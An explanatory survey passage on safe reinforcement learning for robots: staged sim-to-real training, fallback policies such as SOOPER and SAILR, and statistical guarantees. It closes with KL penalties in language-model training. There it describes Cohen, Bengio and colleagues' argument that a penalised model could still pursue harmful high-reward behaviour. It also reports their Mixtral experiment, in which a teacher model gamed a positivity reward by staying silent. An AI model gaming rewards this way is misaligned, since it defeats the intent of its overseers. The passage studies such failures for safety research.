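*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a stage between simulation and the real world, much as car makers test new vehicles on closed tracks before allowing them on public roads. A robot first trains in a wide variety of simulated environments, where failures do not matter. It then trains in the middle stage, called Lab, which uses more realistic environments similar to those where it will work. Failures do matter in this stage, so the robot needs protection from its first attempt.

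The robot therefore brings two policies from simulation. The *performance policy* tries to reach the goal, and the *backup policy* takes over when the performance policy proposes an action that looks too dangerous. Hsu and colleagues train the backup policy with a method based on *reachability analysis*, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can still avoid. The backup policy learns to estimate how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes a given action and then behaves as safely as possible. In its simplest form, the estimate follows the rule

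$$Q(s,a)=\max\Big\{g(s),\ \min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\},$$

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action and g(s) is the distance to the nearest obstacle with a minus sign in front, so that higher values mean more danger. If the robot is one metre from a wall and can't avoid coming within 0.3 metres after its next action, then g(s) is −1 and Q is −0.3. The backup policy takes over if the predicted distance is smaller than a chosen margin.

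This estimate can improve without any collisions, because a robot that passes five centimetres from a chair still gives the backup policy useful information. The safety critic in SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, by contrast, learns from examples labelled only as failures or not. Hsu and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones, including SQRL, in five types of room. Their method reduced safety violations by 4 to 77 per cent during the middle stage, and by 26 to 54 per cent in new rooms afterwards.

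The size of the margin affected how often the robot reached its goal safely. In realistic rooms, it did so in 67.8 per cent of tests with a margin of 0.05, 78.6 per cent with 0.1 and 76.2 per cent with 0.15. The robot passed very close to obstacles when the margin was too small. When it was too large, the backup policy sometimes steered the robot away from the goal and into a tight space it could not escape.

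Both earlier stages were useful. In three types of simple room, skipping the middle stage raised the rate of unsuccessful runs by 8 to 16 per cent. Skipping the simulation stage increased safety violations during the middle stage by 11 to 65 per cent. But collisions still occurred in the middle stage even with both policies in place, so that stage has to happen somewhere collisions are tolerable.

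### A guarantee for rooms the robot has not seen

A robot that does well in the rooms it trained in might do worse in others. Hsu and colleagues use a statistical method called *PAC-Bayes* to limit this drop in performance. The method applies to a family of policies rather than a single one. At the start of each episode, the robot draws random numbers that influence its choices, which could include whether to pass a table on the left or the right. During the middle stage, the neural networks stay fixed and the robot learns only which numbers to draw more often.

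If P₀ is the distribution of these numbers before the middle stage and P is the distribution after it, the guarantee is

$$R_{\text{new}}\ \ge\ R_{\text{Lab}}-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

R_Lab is the average score in the N training rooms, such as the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal without colliding. R_new is the expected score in new rooms of the same kind. The KL term measures how much the distribution has changed, so it penalises a robot for adapting too closely to its training rooms. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those rooms.

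When δ is 1 per cent, the amount subtracted is about 0.2 for 100 rooms and 0.07 for 1,000 rooms, even if the distribution does not change. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version for their final figures, but they still need at least a few hundred rooms for a useful result. In densely furnished rooms, the guaranteed rate of avoiding collisions was 41 per cent after training in 100 rooms, 58 per cent after 500 and 63 per cent after 1,000.

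Policies trained in 1,000 realistic rooms were tested on a real four-legged robot. The robot used a camera to find its way and made three attempts at each of ten locations in a Princeton University building.

| Result | Guaranteed minimum | New simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided collisions | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| Reached the goal without a collision | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |

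The real results were better than the guaranteed minimum on both measures. The backup policy made a large difference. A robot trained in a similar way without one avoided collisions in only 43.3 per cent of the real trials, and its guaranteed minimum was 30.4 per cent. SQRL, which had no guarantee, avoided collisions in 66.7 per cent.

Thirty trials are too few to confirm the guarantee, though. The robot avoided collisions in 26 of them, which is compatible with a true avoidance rate of about 69 to 96 per cent. The guarantee is also modest, since it allows a collision in up to 29 per cent of runs. A delivery company with a limit of 0.01 collisions per trip would need a far stronger result before it could use such a policy as a safe starting point.

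### What the middle stage would have to be

The guarantee covers only new rooms from the same distribution as the training rooms, which were simulated in this experiment. The simulated rooms had realistic layouts and furniture, but the statistics don't cover the move from simulation to a real building. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no shift in distribution between simulated and real rooms. They tried to make this assumption reasonable by basing the simulated motion on measurements of the real robot and choosing real locations similar to the simulated ones.

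A middle stage in several hundred real places would avoid this assumption, as long as they were a fair sample of the places where the robot would later work. The company would then measure how the robot behaves in the real world instead of estimating how wrong its simulators might be. Hsu and colleagues say university researchers can't afford this, but think it could suit companies with large test sites, warehouses or fleets of test cars.

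The guarantee would still be an average over places, so a robot could meet it while colliding often in a few unusual buildings. A milder example came from one of the ten real locations, a room full of desks, where the backup policy kept intervening and the robot failed to finish any of its three attempts.

### Language-model agents trained in artificial environments

AI agents built on large language models face a similar gap when they train in software environments and then work with real users and services. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose describing it with the categories that robotics researchers already use:

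- What the agent observes may change, because real users make typing errors and write in many languages.
- Its available actions may change, because real systems can offer several tools with similar names.
- The results of its actions may change, because real services time out or return incomplete data.
- Rewards may change, because real tools cost time and money that a test environment ignores.

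Their evidence is mainly about observations. In tests they cite, agents had to choose a software tool and fill in the details it needed. When the instructions were in Chinese instead of English, the error rate rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent for GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, and from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B. The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the software expected English.

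These figures measure whether an agent can do its job, not whether it does harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend domain randomization for agents too, for example by training them with random timeouts and misleading tools, and suggest checking risky actions before the agent carries them out. They do not offer a safety guarantee, and the problems that As and colleagues found with domain randomization also apply here. SPiDR's penalty would also be hard to transfer because it needs a distance between predicted states, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between, for example, a deleted file and an email sent to the wrong person.

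An isolated software environment has the same weakness as a yard without people. If the agent's emails go nowhere during training, nobody replies, complains or acts on them, so the agent gets no data about how its messages affect recipients.

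## Whether a safe start stays safe as the learner improves

A delivery robot can start with a policy that is safe on the street and still become dangerous as it learns. Researchers disagree about how to use the safe policy once learning begins. Some copy it and train the copy on the new task. Others keep it unchanged as a fallback that takes control whenever a separate learning policy proposes something too risky.

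### Training on from the safe policy

A safety record applies only to the policy that was tested, so it no longer applies after the first update. Statistical guarantees from test runs assume that future runs come from the same distribution, and changing the policy changes that distribution (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025, *SPoRt*).

Slack between the expected cost and the safety budget offers some protection. If the robot's expected cost is 2 and its budget is 5, an update that raises the cost to 2.1 is still safe. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) adds a multiple of the logarithm of the slack to the learner's objective. The logarithm is about 0.7 when the slack is 2 and −4.6 when it is 0.01, and it keeps falling as the slack approaches zero. This keeps the cost below the budget if the learner takes small enough steps. A step that is too large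 can still push the cost over the budget, while very small steps make learning slow. The paper describes the choice of step size as the main challenge.

*FOSP* (2024) reports that when a safe starting policy is learned from recorded data, training it further with ordinary algorithms often causes an early drop in performance and some safety violations. FOSP instead freezes that policy and trains a new one that gradually learns from it.

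Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, instead found a learner that was too cautious. In a simulated task with a cost limit of 20, it stayed far below the limit but earned less reward than a learner that started from scratch. They attribute this partly to the cost estimates it kept from training on logs. That training deliberately exaggerates the cost of unfamiliar actions, and most recorded actions had zero cost, so the learner avoided trying new ones.

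The other cause was the Lagrangian multiplier, the weight on cost, because nobody knows which starting value suits the inherited policy. If the multiplier starts at 10 and each update changes it by 0.01 times the difference between the cost and the limit, then a cost of 15, which is 5 below the limit, lowers it by only 0.05 per update, and it takes 200 updates to reach zero. Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, adjusts the multiplier faster. Before training resumes, it also re-estimates the safe policy's costs and rewards from the same logs, without the exaggeration. In the same task, it soon found a policy that earned a much higher reward and respected the limit. The new estimates tend to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions, which Chen and colleagues welcome because it encourages exploration, but training among pedestrians would need a safeguard against that optimism.

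### Handing over before the budget runs out

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, keeps the safe policy as a fallback. Unlike the control-switch rule in SaGui, which waits for an unsafe event, it tries to predict when the learner will need help. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to an estimate of the cost still to come. The learner keeps control only if

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau}c_{\tau}+\gamma^{t}Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

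The sum on the left is the cost of the episode up to step t, and d is the safety budget. Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the robot takes the proposed action now and the fallback controls every step after that.

Suppose the budget is 5, the cost so far is 2 and discounting is negligible. The robot's new policy proposes to pass a pram on the left, with an estimated further cost of 2.5. The total is 4.5, so the robot goes ahead. If the policy had proposed to squeeze between the pram and a wall, with an estimated further cost of 3.4, the total would have been 5.4 and the fallback would have taken over.

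The rule works because it always leaves a way to finish with an expected total within the limit. Once the robot has passed the pram, the fallback can complete the delivery with an expected total of at most 4.5, so it takes over if the new policy's next proposal is too risky. A particular delivery may still end above 5 through bad luck, because the guarantee covers only the expected total.

SOOPER uses several neural networks to predict each action's outcome. Where their predictions differ, it adds a penalty to the predicted cost, much as SPiDR does with simulators. The 3.4 for squeezing past the pram might consist of 1.9 for the predicted danger and 1.5 for disagreement. If further data halve the disagreement, the estimate falls to 2.65, the total becomes 4.65, and the robot may try the manoeuvre. Even at the beginning of learning, SOOPER can give the new policy control for part of an episode,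 whereas OptPess-LP must at first run its safe policy for whole episodes.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, their method SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. They assume that the fallback policy is safe under every model that is plausible at the start, and that the true dynamics always lie within the learned model's range of plausible dynamics. They also assume that small changes in state or action have limited effects, and that random disturbances follow a bell curve. SOOPER still stayed within the budget when they added a different kind of disturbance to the robots' actions, of up to an eighth of each control's full range.

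Discounting weakens the formal guarantee for long episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost 200 steps into a delivery counts for 13 per cent of its value, so the rule would accept a much larger danger late in the trip than early on. The experiments measured costs without discounting, which is a stricter test.

### Learning to need the fallback less

A robot that keeps triggering its fallback stays safe but improves little at its job. SOOPER's planning discourages this. The new policy trains mostly in episodes simulated by the learned model, where it can try anything. Each simulated episode ends when the fallback would have taken over in reality, and the policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from there.

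Suppose a short cut earns 10 points before the fallback takes over, and the fallback would earn another 20 by driving slowly to the door, for a total of 30. A slightly longer route that never triggers the fallback earns 40, so the robot learns to take it. If the simulation left out the handover, the short cut might appear to be worth 70 points, and the robot would keep trying a route it could never finish.

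Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings. Without them, the learner continued to incur high costs in two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a race car. When episodes could end early, it used the fallback less and less as training went on. Training the new policy directly on costs, with the same handover rule, was also safe, but the robots learned more slowly and earned less reward.

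The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where its networks disagree. These visits provide the data that shrink the safety margins, so the robot gains access to more policies while it works on its task. Earlier methods often had a separate exploration phase, during which the robot might do its job arbitrarily badly. Wendl and colleagues can instead limit the total regret over N episodes, which grows at most in proportion to

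$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. Γ itself grows with the amount of data, and the average loss per episode is certain to shrink towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. The bound is therefore useful for smooth, predictable dynamics and may be useless for irregular ones.

### How SOOPER performed

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with several algorithms that started from the same safe policies. Two of these were standard methods for constrained problems that simply continued training the safe policy.

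| Task | Source of the safe policy | Result with SOOPER |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | SPiDR, in simulators with different dynamics | Within budget throughout, and at least as much reward as any other method that was |
| Pole on a cart, seen through a camera | Simulator with different dynamics | The only method within budget throughout |
| Simulated navigation | Two million recorded steps | Within budget, with more reward than the alternatives |
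| Real race car | Simulator | Within budget, with about twice the safe policy's reward |
| Real race car | About ten minutes of recorded driving | Within budget, with more reward than the safe policy |

The real car had to get past three tyres to reach a goal, receiving a new command 60 times a second. The researchers repeated the training five times and reported the average cost after each round. As in the SPiDR tests, harder collisions had a higher cost, so the car could touch a tyre and still stay within the budget.

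Another experiment suggests that the two sides of the dispute are partly compatible. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, which made it harder to find, and gave the learner 200 episodes. SOOPER failed to learn the task in that time when it used the safe policy only as a fallback and trained its new policy from scratch, but it succeeded when the new policy started as a copy of the safe one. A robot that started from the same copy with only an emergency brake as its fallback was safe but learned more slowly. The safe policy was useful both as a starting point and as a fallback, but only its use as a fallback provides the guarantee.

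The method still relies on episodes that end with a reset. Wendl and colleagues list learning from one continuous run as an open problem, along with enforcing limits that must hold with high probability in particular states. For a delivery robot that works all day, someone would have to decide when to reset the running total of costs. Resetting it after every parcel would give the robot a full budget for the next delivery, even if the last one had damaged its brakes.

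### Fallbacks that sometimes fail

The guarantee also depends on a fallback that works from wherever it takes over. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a fallback that was less certain to work, using a real robot arm. They trained three components in advance: a policy for the task, a *recovery policy* for getting out of trouble, and a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead. They then kept training the task policy but froze the other two components, because there were too few examples of failure to update the recovery policy reliably.

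The arm had to push a fragile object around a wall, push an object past a moving obstacle, and kick a ball without letting it roll out of bounds. With the frozen components, it had 73.1 per cent fewer failures over 50 training episodes per task than an arm that continued training without them. In simulation the average reduction was 43.6 per cent, but each task still had between about 880 and 3,400 failed episodes in a million steps. That is a large improvement for a workshop, but far from enough for a robot whose failures injure people.

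Li and colleagues also trained three standard safe-learning algorithms from the same starting policy. In one pushing task, these ended with average returns between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for the method with a fallback. Li and colleagues suspect that the standard algorithms quickly move the policy away from the situations it was trained on, so it loses the skill it started with. The comparison covers only reward, so it does not show which method had fewer failures.

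Preparing the frozen components took 30 to 60 minutes of remote control per task. Part of that time was spent deliberately steering the arm into failures, so even this fallback needed a place where failures were acceptable.

### Comparing an action with the backup's own risk

An older method, SAILR, uses a different test for handing over control (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*). The backup policy takes over if the proposed action raises the estimated probability of failure by more than a threshold, compared with what the backup would do in the same state.

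The difference matters when every option is risky. Suppose a robot is halfway across a road and has an 8 per cent chance of being hit even if the backup drives. A rule that blocks any action with a risk above 5 per cent would block everything. With a threshold of 0.1 percentage points, SAILR would allow an action with a risk of 8.05 per cent, because that is only 0.05 points above the backup's risk.

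If the estimates are exact and the threshold is zero, the robot is never more likely to fail during training than the backup would be on its own. With a threshold above zero, small increases in risk can add up, as they do with shields, but the total extra risk is at most the threshold divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 could raise the probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.11.

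A zero threshold can be stricter than the budget requires. If the backup's expected cost is 2 and the budget is 5, SAILR holds the robot to an expected cost of 2 and leaves the remaining 3 unused, whereas SOOPER lets the robot use it.

SAILR is also meant to produce a policy that is safe without the backup. During training, each intervention ends the episode from the learner's point of view and incurs a penalty, so the learner comes to avoid the actions that trigger it. Let R be the size of this penalty and P the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention. If the learner's return in this modified task is within ε of the highest possible, its loss of reward compared with the best policy is at most

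$$\Big(R+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P+\varepsilon,$$

and its risk exceeds the risk during training by at most ε/R.

With γ at 0.99 and rewards between zero and one, the largest possible return is 100. If the backup would interrupt the best policy in a tenth of cases and R is one, the learner may lose about 10 points, plus ε. The safety bound is more sensitive to small shortfalls in learning. Coming within half a point of the optimum is excellent by most standards, but the bound would still allow the learner's probability of failure to rise by 0.5 once the backup is removed. Raising R to 10 would cut the allowed increase to 0.05 and barely change the reward bound, provided the learner still came equally close to the optimum.

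In experiments with a simulated running robot, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer failures during training than standard methods. One version, which used a simple rule of thumb to decide when to intervene, had no failures during training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe on its own. Wagener and colleagues think the rule sometimes left the learner with no action that would avoid an intervention, so it could not learn to manage without help. A perfect record with a fallback is therefore weak evidence that a company can safely remove the fallback.

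### Limiting how far the policy can move

In SPoRt, Cloete and colleagues start with a safe policy that chooses its actions partly at random, and limit how much more likely the new policy can make any action. If the limit α is 1.12 and the safe policy accelerates with probability 0.01 in some state, the new policy may accelerate there with probability at most 0.0112. Before every action, the method replaces the new policy with the closest one that satisfies this limit. It needs neither a fallback nor a model of the dangers.

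Over T steps, any particular sequence of actions can become at most α^T times as likely. The same holds for all the sequences that end in an accident, so

$$\text{new risk}\ \le\ \alpha^{T}\times\text{old risk}.$$

Designers can estimate the safe policy's risk by testing it, and they then have a limit on the new policy's risk before they run it. This makes SPoRt the closest thing to a guarantee for designers who want to continue training from the safe policy.

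The exponent makes the guarantee hard to obtain. Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. They shortened the episodes to 21 steps, partly by having the robot choose actions a tenth as often. They ran about 10,000 test episodes and found that the safe policy's risk was at most 0.009. The table gives the results for policies trained under the limit.

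| Limit α | Guaranteed maximum risk | Maximum risk estimated from 1,000 tests | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safe policy) | 0.009 | About 0.025 | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 0.1 | About 0.025 | 13.7 |
| 100 | None | About 0.025 | 12.0 |

The robot became 2 per cent faster, but the guaranteed limit on its risk became 11 times higher. The guarantee becomes meaningless at an α of about 1.25, although the tests showed no sign of greater danger even at an α of 100. Episodes in the SaGui experiments last 1,000 steps. Keeping the increase in risk to a factor of ten over that many steps would require an α of about 1.0023, which would leave the robot almost no room to learn.

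How the new policy is trained also matters. When Cloete and colleagues applied a limit of 100 to a policy that had been trained only for speed, it reached the goal in 11.3 steps but entered the hazard much more often.

### Penalties in language-model training

Developers of language models often use a similar restraint. They first train a *base model* to predict human writing, then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers, with a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is usually based on *KL divergence*, which compares how likely an output is under the new model and under the base model by taking the logarithm of the ratio, averaged over the new model's outputs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) argues that training for reward alone makes a model collapse into a narrow range of outputs. With the penalty, training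 amounts to treating the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence for updating it, so an output that the base model would never produce remains impossible.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, object that the base model only imitates people who behave acceptably. It may give a small probability to something those people would never do, because it cannot rule that behaviour out. The new model can then do it for a limited penalty. A total KL divergence of 10 is enough for the new model to always do something the base model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Ten thousand test conversations with the base model, the number of episodes Cloete and colleagues used, would probably not reveal that behaviour.

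More training data help surprisingly little. For any theory of how people act, another makes the same predictions until some new event, such as the opening of a particular bridge, and then predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. Both theories fit the existing data, and the second is only slightly more complicated, so a predictor that considers a wide range of theories has to give it some weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that, after such an event, a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to an ideal predictor of this kind, however safely the people in the data behaved. If the highest reward comes from something harmful, the penalty for departing from the predictor may not prevent it.

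They looked for a milder version of this in Mixtral, an open language model. The model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a KL limit of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored 0.5 out of 1. Switching to silence used most of the KL allowance, and staying silent after that used very little more. Longer conversations with the same limit did not make the teacher any more like the base model. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching as better 89 per cent of the time.

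The experiment supports the claim that a learner can switch to simple behaviour with little penalty. It does not test whether a model would exploit an unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training were too weak for that. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run, so it is uncertain how closely the theorem describes real models.

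Their proposed remedy resembles the pessimism in SOOPER. The imitator would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory of the people's behavior assigns to it. If one of these theories gives an action zero probability, the new model could not take that action. Where the theories disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder would be the probability that the model asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a model that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people themselves. They leave open how to build such an imitator in practice.
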